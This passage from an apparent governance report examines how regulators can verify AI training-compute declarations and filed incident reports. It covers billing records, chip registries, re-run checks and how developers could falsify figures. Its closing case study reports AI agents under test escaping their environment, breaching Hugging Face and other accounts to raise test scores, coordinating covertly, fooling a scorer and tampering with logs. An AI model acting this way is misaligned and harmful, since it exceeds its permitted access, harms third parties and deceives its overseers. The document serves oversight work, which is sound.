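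Energy readings for a whole building are less useful. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. At present, energy readings can catch a declaration that is several times too low, but they aren't precise enough to show whether a model's compute was 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25.

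### Working backwards from test scores

The aggregator can measure the finished model's performance without using the developer's records. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model gets steadily better at predicting text it hasn't seen as its parameters, data and compute increase. This improvement in turn predicts its scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Erben and colleagues suggest using these relationships to infer compute from benchmark scores. A regulator could use this method for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold.

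Epoch AI already estimates training compute from benchmark scores when it knows little about a model's training. It collects scores on many benchmarks for models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. It checks the result by repeating the estimate with some of the scores left out, and takes into account what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

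The curve only holds for models trained about equally efficiently. Suppose the reference models needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new developer's better algorithms reach it with a quarter of the compute. The new developer truthfully reports 7.5 × 10^24, but the curve gives 3 × 10^25. The aggregator can't distinguish this developer from one that used 3 × 10^25 and declared a quarter of it. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing only models of similar efficiency. For leading models from 2024, it used only those at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But efficiency is hard to judge without knowing the compute, which is the figure being checked.

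Reinforcement learning has weakened the link further. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, gives figures for the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

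OpenAI's models show a larger effect. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, but index scores of 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. An aggregator that looked only at the scores would probably conclude that o1 had taken more compute than GPT-4.5. The scores come from tests run under differing conditions, so small differences mean little, but those conditions are hard to accept as the whole explanation for a 15.5-point gap between two models with the same loss.

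### How accurate are outside estimates?

Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure also provides a rare test of outsiders' compute estimates. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's account of Kaplan's post. That figure includes post-training, and many models used considerably less, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. On the day of Kaplan's post, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

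One reply to backslashN shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had assumed 120 training tokens per parameter and about 650 billion active parameters, a figure that depended partly on Anthropic's profit margins and on how efficiently its chips serve customers. These assumptions imply 7.8 × 10^13 training tokens, so the parameter-based formula gives 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

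After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25. These two modest changes together cut the total to about a quarter of the earlier estimate. When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, fewer parameters also mean fewer tokens, so an error in the parameter count enters the result twice. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for these models, so the new estimate is no better tested than the old one.

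Epoch AI's stated uncertainty makes allowance for errors of this size. It gives each entry in its database one of three labels, and each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3. An estimate from known hardware and training time belongs here even if Epoch AI has to assume a normal utilisation.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
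- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31. Epoch AI puts its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 here, because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time.

A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP represents a range from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, which includes both the EU and the Californian thresholds. An aggregator cannot use such an estimate to contradict a declaration, but it may help in choosing which developers to ask first.

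Anthropic didn't name the estimates it considered too high or give totals for individual models, so nobody can work out from its statement how far off Epoch AI or anyone else was. An estimate could be four times too high and still fall within a "likely" range. The errors apparently leaned the same way, which should worry an aggregator because averaging many outside estimates removes random errors but not a mistake they all share. The most likely shared mistake is assuming that a very capable model, or a very rich developer, must have used a great deal of compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total covers the whole company and doesn't show how much went into any one training run.

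McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. He also warns that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss some capable models, and says that Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models would apparently fall below California's compute threshold. California doesn't collect compute figures, so its officials had only estimates, which were too high, until Anthropic volunteered the information.

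The disclosure is still a developer's statement about itself, though it is somewhat credible because publishing it puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, as McCandlish acknowledges, and because Anthropic is arguing for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. But it contains no token counts, chip hours or utilisation figures, so an aggregator can't apply either formula. Developers guard such details. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An aggregator will usually need legal powers to get the inputs, and may have to keep them confidential.

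### When every number comes from the developer

Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The true total is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run takes 79 days and about 26 gigawatt-hours. To appear to be under the EU threshold, the developer declares 5 trillion tokens, 26 days and 9 gigawatt-hours. Both formulas now give 9 × 10^24 FLOP, utilisation is still a normal 40%, and the energy is consistent with the other figures.

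Every check passes because the developer divided every figure by three. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods would not detect fraudulent reporting, because direct verification needs access to the hardware. Agreement among a developer's own numbers is good evidence that nobody made a careless mistake, but much weaker evidence that the numbers are true.

Test scores are the only evidence in this example that the developer can't simply rewrite. They might well suggest a figure closer to 2.7 × 10^25. But the developer can reply that its algorithms are three times as efficient as its competitors', and that reply is harder to dismiss after Anthropic's disclosure.

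The calculations still make lying harder, because a developer that invents a total must also supply chips, dates, tokens, utilisation and energy figures that fit it, and keep them all consistent through every later amendment and across everyone who handles the records. Other companies may also hold some of these details. For example, if the developer rented its 10,000 chips, the cloud provider would have a bill covering the 79 days.

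## Testing compute declarations against outside evidence

Outside evidence has to establish whether a declared compute figure is true and whether anyone trained a large model without declaring it. Evidence that helps with one question may be useless for the other. For example, a cloud provider's bill can show that a training run declared as 26 days lasted 79, but it won't expose an undeclared run by a customer officials don't know about, because they won't know to request that customer's bill.

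*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on treaties between states, divides verification into four checks. For declared work, a verifier must check that the developer did what it described and that the result complies with the rules. For undeclared work, it must check that known data centres weren't put to extra uses and that there are no hidden ones. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the system is only about as reliable as that check. An aggregator could spend its entire budget checking declared totals and still miss a developer with an unlisted data centre.

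### What a cloud provider can show

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep usage records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these records are enough to work out roughly what kind of work a customer did and how much compute it took. But providers can't tell what data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless they look at the customer's code and data.

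*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a way to audit these records. The provider would gather its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, apply the hardware-based formula, and report the totals twice a year to the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) or to accredited auditors. The audit is meant for export controls, but an aggregator could use the same report. In the example of the 10,000 rented chips, the report would show three times the declared compute, and the developer would have to explain the extra 53 days.

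A developer whose rented compute exceeds its declaration might have a good explanation. Erben and colleagues note that a customer's rented compute only gives an upper limit on the size of its training run, because the customer may also have used the same chips to answer users' questions or run experiments that don't count. Billing records are therefore better evidence that a model is below a compute threshold than that it is above one. If all the compute a developer rented comes to less than 10^25 FLOP, even assuming generous utilisation, and it had no other chips, its model is below the EU threshold.

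Providers can narrow down what a customer ran by looking at how the chips behaved. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to Ansari, but nobody had systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has since reported a small test of this kind. Kimpson used a coil that senses current from outside the cable to record 23.4 hours of GPU activity, covering idle time, training and inference (running a finished model). Kimpson then trained a monitor to recognize idle time and inference and flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

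The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and an aggregator could wait for alarms from several chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the monitor learns from a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on declared work. An independent party would have to supervise the recording.

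### Customers who use several providers

A developer could avoid detection by splitting a large workload among several compute providers, because each provider sees only its own share. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to money laundering, where people break up a large payment to stay below a bank's reporting limit. The paper proposes that providers, like banks, identify their customers and report large workloads to a central body, using customer codes instead of names if privacy requires it. The central body would then add up each customer's workloads, counting both those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange data, and carry out an inspection if the total passes the threshold.

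For this to work, providers have to report workloads far smaller than the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting at 10^24 operations where the threshold is 10^26. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in less than twelve days, so the reports would include many firms that are nowhere near the threshold. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection. They also argue that a customer can disguise a training run only to a limited extent, because it can add fake activity but can't remove the operations the run needs.

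The argument is plausible, but Seferis and Fist didn't test it on providers' records. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, that all of them cooperate, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist note that the method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a large model almost independently, with hardly any data passing between the parts. In the experiments they reviewed, such training was still about a thousand times smaller than the largest runs.

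Pooling records also requires each provider to know who its customers are, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC). DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* describes such a rule for cloud companies, proposed in early 2024. Providers would have had to identify foreign customers and report any transaction that could lead to the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal rested partly on Biden's now-revoked executive order.

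Customer checks returned in November 2026 as part of an export control. Chip suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule counts linked sites together and also covers customers that train models on behalf of such companies. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so any restricted customer that could train such a model in the usual two to four months would exceed the limit.

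Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to know about their customers' customers, but that existing contracts may not give them this information.

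The rule helps an aggregator indirectly, because data centres around the world now have a commercial reason to find out who ultimately uses their chips. It does nothing to check the compute that an American or European developer declares.

### When the developer and the provider belong to one group

The checks described so far assume that the cloud provider has no stake in what the developer declares, which is often untrue for the largest models. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the biggest cloud companies or in partnership with them. Meta used its own data centres, OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic worked with Amazon and Google. A provider that owns part of a developer, or depends on it for revenue, has little reason to contradict its declaration. If the developer owns the data centre, there may be only an internal record instead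 of a bill, and the managers responsible for the declaration can alter that record.

Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, so that a company can't escape them by claiming it isn't its own customer. This would at least create a record. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could also help assign blame. If a provider must report violations it could reasonably be expected to notice, failing to report one is evidence that it was involved.

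Neither measure makes the record independent, so the aggregator should treat an internal log as part of the developer's own filing. Better evidence comes from companies outside the group, such as the chip maker that sold the hardware or the utility that supplied the electricity, though they know much less about what the chips did. A utility can confirm that a site drew 22 megawatts for 68 days, but it can't tell which model the site was training. Google designs some of its own AI chips, so even the sales record may be partly internal.

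### Data centres in other countries

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the European Commission would often need records from a company in another country. It could try to enforce EU law abroad or reach an agreement with the other government, but both are slow. Erben and colleagues also consider a voluntary approach, in which developers ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof.

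The Commission could go a little further with its existing powers by including cloud invoices in the documentation it requests. It could also ask the developer to let the cloud provider confirm them directly, because a developer could edit its own copy. A refusal would give the Commission good reason to look harder, though it wouldn't prove anything against the developer.

The United States has more leverage because so many AI chips fall under its export controls. The November rule applies to data centre operators outside the country, including non-American ones. But its legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS had lobbied for a new law on the subject.

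The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can rent data centres in other jurisdictions to get around checks that depend on where the hardware is. For this reason, Heim and colleagues think oversight through cloud providers will succeed only if many countries adopt it.

### Looking for clusters that nobody declared

An aggregator can look for an unknown cluster by tracking chips or by searching for the data centre that houses them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips. Secret data centres may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. But the chips come through a narrow supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

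A chip registry would give each chip an identifier and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. A simpler version would require chip makers to disclose large sales. Some buyers publicise their purchases voluntarily, as Meta did when it announced plans for 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could cross the EU compute threshold in about 20 hours. Ownership records can therefore show which companies are able to train a large model, but not whether they have done so.

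Registries also lose track of chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that restricted Nvidia B300s recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. One remedy is to check each chip's approximate location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from elsewhere.

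Searching for data centres means combining satellite images, heat signatures, electricity use, planning records and news reports. Governments, satellite companies and utilities hold most of this evidence. Baker and colleagues regard this evidence as a supplement, because a state could put a data centre underground or underwater, or disguise it as another kind of facility. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then compare the number of chips at a site with the electricity it draws.

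Underground data centres are mainly a concern for treaties. A company that sells a model in Europe has to make its existence public, and a cluster big enough to train it is hard to keep out of the news. A map of large clusters is most useful to an aggregator such as the Commission as a list of companies to contact. The aggregator can compare the companies that own or rent such clusters with the companies that have filed declarations, and write to any that appear only on the map.

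### Compute accounting

Even when an aggregator knows about a cluster, the developer may have used it for an undeclared run. To check for this through compute accounting, the aggregator estimates how much work the chips could have done, subtracts the uses it has verified, and asks about the remainder.

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

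100,000 × 10^15 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the aggregator can verify uses that add up to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The remaining 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10% of estimated capacity, is enough for three training runs at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But a 10% error in the capacity estimate could produce the same remainder when no use is missing, or hide a real one. To rule out even one hidden run at the threshold, the aggregator would need to know the capacity to within about 3%. The 30% margin that the Commission allows in declarations, applied to this capacity, would be enough for nine such runs.

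Accuracy of 3% is hard to achieve because utilisation varies widely. Baker and colleagues put the range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. They describe three ways to deal with this variation.

The simplest test is to count chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. If the aggregator assumes 50% utilisation but an honest developer managed only 40%, the declared work will account for only 80% of the developer's chip-hours, and the developer will seem to be hiding 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the aggregator assumes 40% and the developer achieves 50%, the developer can hide that same amount. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that developers can reach in practice, and offering technical help to those that fall short.

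The aggregator could instead estimate operations from each chip's power draw. This avoids guessing the utilisation, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, the temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. The estimate also includes operations repeated to save memory, which the Commission's rules exclude. The third option is to check whether the detailed pattern of power use or network traffic fits the declared work. Kimpson's monitor uses a simple, related method.

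A remainder isn't proof of wrongdoing either. Chips sit idle or break down, and developers use them for abandoned experiments and for serving customers. To shrink the remainder, the developer has to document all of this, and the aggregator has to verify it. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, that would mean checking a huge amount of activity unrelated to training, which seems out of proportion to what current laws require. Accounting is more practical for a smaller cluster that a developer uses mainly for training. With 32,000 chips over the same 90 days, a 10% error equals the compute of about one threshold-sized run.

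### Re-running random parts of the work

An aggregator could verify a declared use of compute by repeating a few randomly chosen pieces of the training run, which takes much less compute than repeating the whole run.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes an early and influential proposal based on this idea. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Software inside each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to each snapshot they found. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

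Inspecting a random sample of chips makes large violations easy to catch. If 10,000 of a company's 100,000 chips took part in an undeclared run and each kept a trace of it, a random sample of 29 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design with unsolved problems. It also would not cover many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already in use, because they lacked the necessary security features.

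Re-running can work without special chips if the developer saves its model at regular intervals. The aggregator picks two neighbouring snapshots, starts from the earlier one, repeats the declared training steps on the declared data, and checks whether it arrives at the later one. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the aggregator checks *n* of them at random, then:

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

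If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% are false, that chance falls to 26%, and the aggregator needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. For a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP divided into 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the work, which would take 1,000 H100s about 24 days. Shorter segments would reduce the repeated work, but the developer would have to store more snapshots.

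Repeating a segment also shows how much compute it took, and multiplying that amount by the number of segments gives an estimate of the total that doesn't depend on the developer's arithmetic.

Random checks are less likely to catch a false record when few of its segments are false. Suppose a developer leaves most of a training run out of its record, and the only sign is one unexplained jump between two snapshots. If the record has 10,000 segments, checking 300 at random gives a 3% chance of finding the false one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need little compute and cover every segment, such as looking for abrupt changes in the weights. Researchers have tried these tests only in limited experiments, and a developer might find ways to defeat them.

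Reinforcement learning also makes one of the better defences harder to use. That defence requires the developer to process its training data in a verifiably random order, so that it can't arrange the data to produce a result it chose in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model often generates its own data as it trains, so there is no fixed dataset to shuffle.

### Reproducibility and false alarms

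Honest training is hard to repeat exactly. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different but equally valid parameters, so there is no single correct result to compare with. Starting from a saved snapshot removes most of this variation. Tiny differences remain because computers round numbers and, on many chips, the order of additions varies from run to run. Using a different type of chip adds further differences.

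Results can vary randomly between identical runs, so the aggregator needs a tolerance loose enough to accept honest runs but tight enough to reject false ones. In some experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Developers can also reduce the variation, as Google DeepMind did by training the first Gemini models on a system that gives the same result every time.

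A single mismatch is a poor basis for an accusation, because small error rates add up over many checks. If an honestly declared segment fails the comparison 0.1% of the time, 300 checks will produce at least one failure for 26% of honest developers. If it fails 1% of the time, 95% of honest developers will have at least one failure, the same rate at which the aggregator would catch a developer that falsified 1% of its segments.

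The aggregator can rerun the segment. A mismatch caused by a random hardware fault will probably disappear, while one caused by a false record should persist. If the mismatch persists, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, before considering anything harsher.

### Checking without seeing trade secrets

Repeating a training segment requires the model, code and data, which are among the developer's most valuable assets. One solution is to repeat it on a small computing cluster that the aggregator and the developer both guard. The aggregator provides and secures the chips, so it can trust the result. The developer controls everything that leaves the cluster and releases little more than a pass or a fail.

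Confidential computing tries to do the same inside the chip. Both sides submit encrypted inputs to a program they have agreed on, the hardware keeps the inputs hidden while the program runs, and a digital signature shows that the answer came from that program. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this for safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined. In April 2026 Ansari described existing versions for AI chips as limited to single chips, whereas the largest training runs use thousands. Confidential computing also has security flaws. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's confidential computing and related technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers confidential computing already usable for some checks, but probably not secure against every state.

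Regulators may not need such elaborate methods. Much of this research is about the United States and China checking each other when neither is willing to show the other its models. A regulator that deals with companies in its own market can demand documents by law and keep them confidential.

The aggregator could also ask for a fingerprint of the training logs when the developer files its declaration. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. The developer keeps its logs and, in a later dispute, has to produce logs that match the fingerprint. This wouldn't prove that the original logs were true, but it would stop a developer from rewriting them unnoticed once questions arise. It needs no new hardware and costs almost nothing, yet none of the current laws requires it.

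### What works now and what has to wait

Baker and colleagues combine most of these methods in a six-layer framework. Three layers are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. Each layer should be able to check declared work and detect undeclared work largely without the others, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

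No such system exists yet. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Cable taps, for example, pose a large engineering problem. The data passing through one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the device would have to record small samples or analyse the data on the spot. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

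The table shows how ready the main methods are, mostly based on Ansari's 2026 ratings. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Method | What it can help to find | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Understated totals | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | Both understated totals and undeclared runs | Usable now, with a right of entry |
| Power monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Usable now for rough detection |
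| Customer identification | Undeclared runs on rented chips | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Undeclared clusters | Near-term |
| Re-running samples | False training records | Needs research |
| Confidential computing for large runs | Understated totals, without exposing secrets | Needs research |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Both understated totals and undeclared runs | Needs research |

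In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed would take years of research, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. However, inspectors can't cover every data centre, and a chip count doesn't show how the chips were used in the past.

Counting operations on the chip would come closest to answering the aggregator's original question. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track floating-point operations, but its designers meant them to help find software faults, not to stop an owner from lowering the count. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop a proper version of such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Even if work had begun when that survey appeared in April 2026, the counters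 would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034. Experts on the UN panel gave estimates ranging from two years to never for when states could rely on such hardware to check each other.

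## Checking an incident report that has been filed

To check an incident report, the aggregator has to find out who else saw what happened, obtain their records, and decide what to believe where the accounts conflict. It can't check the report by recalculating a number, as it can with a compute declaration, because the report describes events.

The aggregator checks a filed report in six steps. It checks that the form is complete, matches the report with others of the same event, classifies it, compares the accounts, asks for evidence, and gives the entry a status. A breach at the company Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example, because the company responsible, the company affected and a team of outside researchers all published accounts.

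### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials (keys and passwords) used by its services. From more than 17,000 recorded events, it concluded that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but it couldn't tell which model they ran on, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). It had found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' data or altered public models.

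Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to improve their test scores.

OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

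In late July, Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI says experimental AI hacked additional online accounts during security test* (2026) reported that the agents had also got into four accounts on other online services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, products or services.

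*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs.

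Neither of the two main aggregators had to establish much of this. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

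### Is the report complete, and is it new?

Suppose OpenAI had filed a report in California on 21 July anyway. The state's form has four required fields. OpenAI could have filled the main one with "on 11 July our agents entered another company's systems during a test" and completed the report by adding a reason and a note about internal use. But an official couldn't have checked the report, because it didn't identify the affected company, the model or who held the records. A form could include fields for all three without taking a developer much longer to complete. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents also wanted common formats for incident reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

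Even the date of an incident can be ambiguous. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents first reached the open internet by 26 May. They entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Any of these could be "the date of the critical safety incident" that California's form asks for. Separate fields for when the incident started, ended and was discovered would remove most of the confusion.

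The aggregator then must check whether it already holds a report of the same event. If Hugging Face had reported the breach on 16 July, it could not have named the developer. A brief report from OpenAI might have left out the victim, in which case a search by company name would have found no match. Technical details, such as the credentials or network addresses involved, are much better for matching than names, and a cancelled credential connected the two companies in the real case. The companies could file these details in coded form, like the fingerprints suggested earlier for training logs, so that the aggregator could compare them without holding a list of working passwords.

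A second report of the same event often contains something new, so the aggregator should link duplicates rather than delete them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

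The opposite mistake is to merge separate events that look alike. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach. An official who had combined them in July would have needed the original reports to separate them again.

### One event, several classifications

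Whether the Hugging Face breach counts as an incident depends on whose definition the aggregator uses. The table includes two public collections: the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Definition | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable, according to state officials |
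| EU AI Act | OpenAI notified the authorities, but the duty may not cover the unreleased model |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Fits the definition of a control incident, which developers may report voluntarily |
| AI Incident Database | Fits "harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment, if a break-in counts as harm to property |
| OECD monitor | Labelled an incident, in an entry that also covers other breaches |

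California's answer is defensible but not obvious. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the cases that require injury. The fourth case covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The agents tried to trick an automated scoring system and tamper with logs, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. One official could reasonably say that this fits, while another could reply that fooling a scorer isn't the same as subverting a developer's controls, or that the episode didn't show the "materially increased" catastrophic risk the law requires. The outside researchers published their findings only in late August, so an official who classified the event in July should have reviewed it then.

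The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach. If they don't, the Commission's legal claim to information is weakest for the model it most needs to know about.

Two people can also disagree when they use the same definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) reviews the problems the database's editors met in cataloguing more than 750 incidents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed one of the schemes for classifying these incidents, and repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and instructions to make annotators agree more often. The revisions reduced disagreement but didn't remove it, partly because annotators had different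 cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm, such as a violation of rights, was especially hard to classify because annotators often couldn't tell whether it had happened or only might have.

The paper gives no figure for how often annotators agreed. An aggregator could measure this for itself by having two reviewers classify the same reports separately. Suppose they each label 70 of 100 reports as incidents and 30 as near misses, and agree on 80. That sounds good, but two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

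kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The reviewers therefore achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. Disagreement between reviewers affects statistics as well as single cases. If a reviewer who labels 70 of 100 reports as incidents is replaced by one who labels 85, the recorded number of incidents will rise by 21% even if incidents have not become more common.

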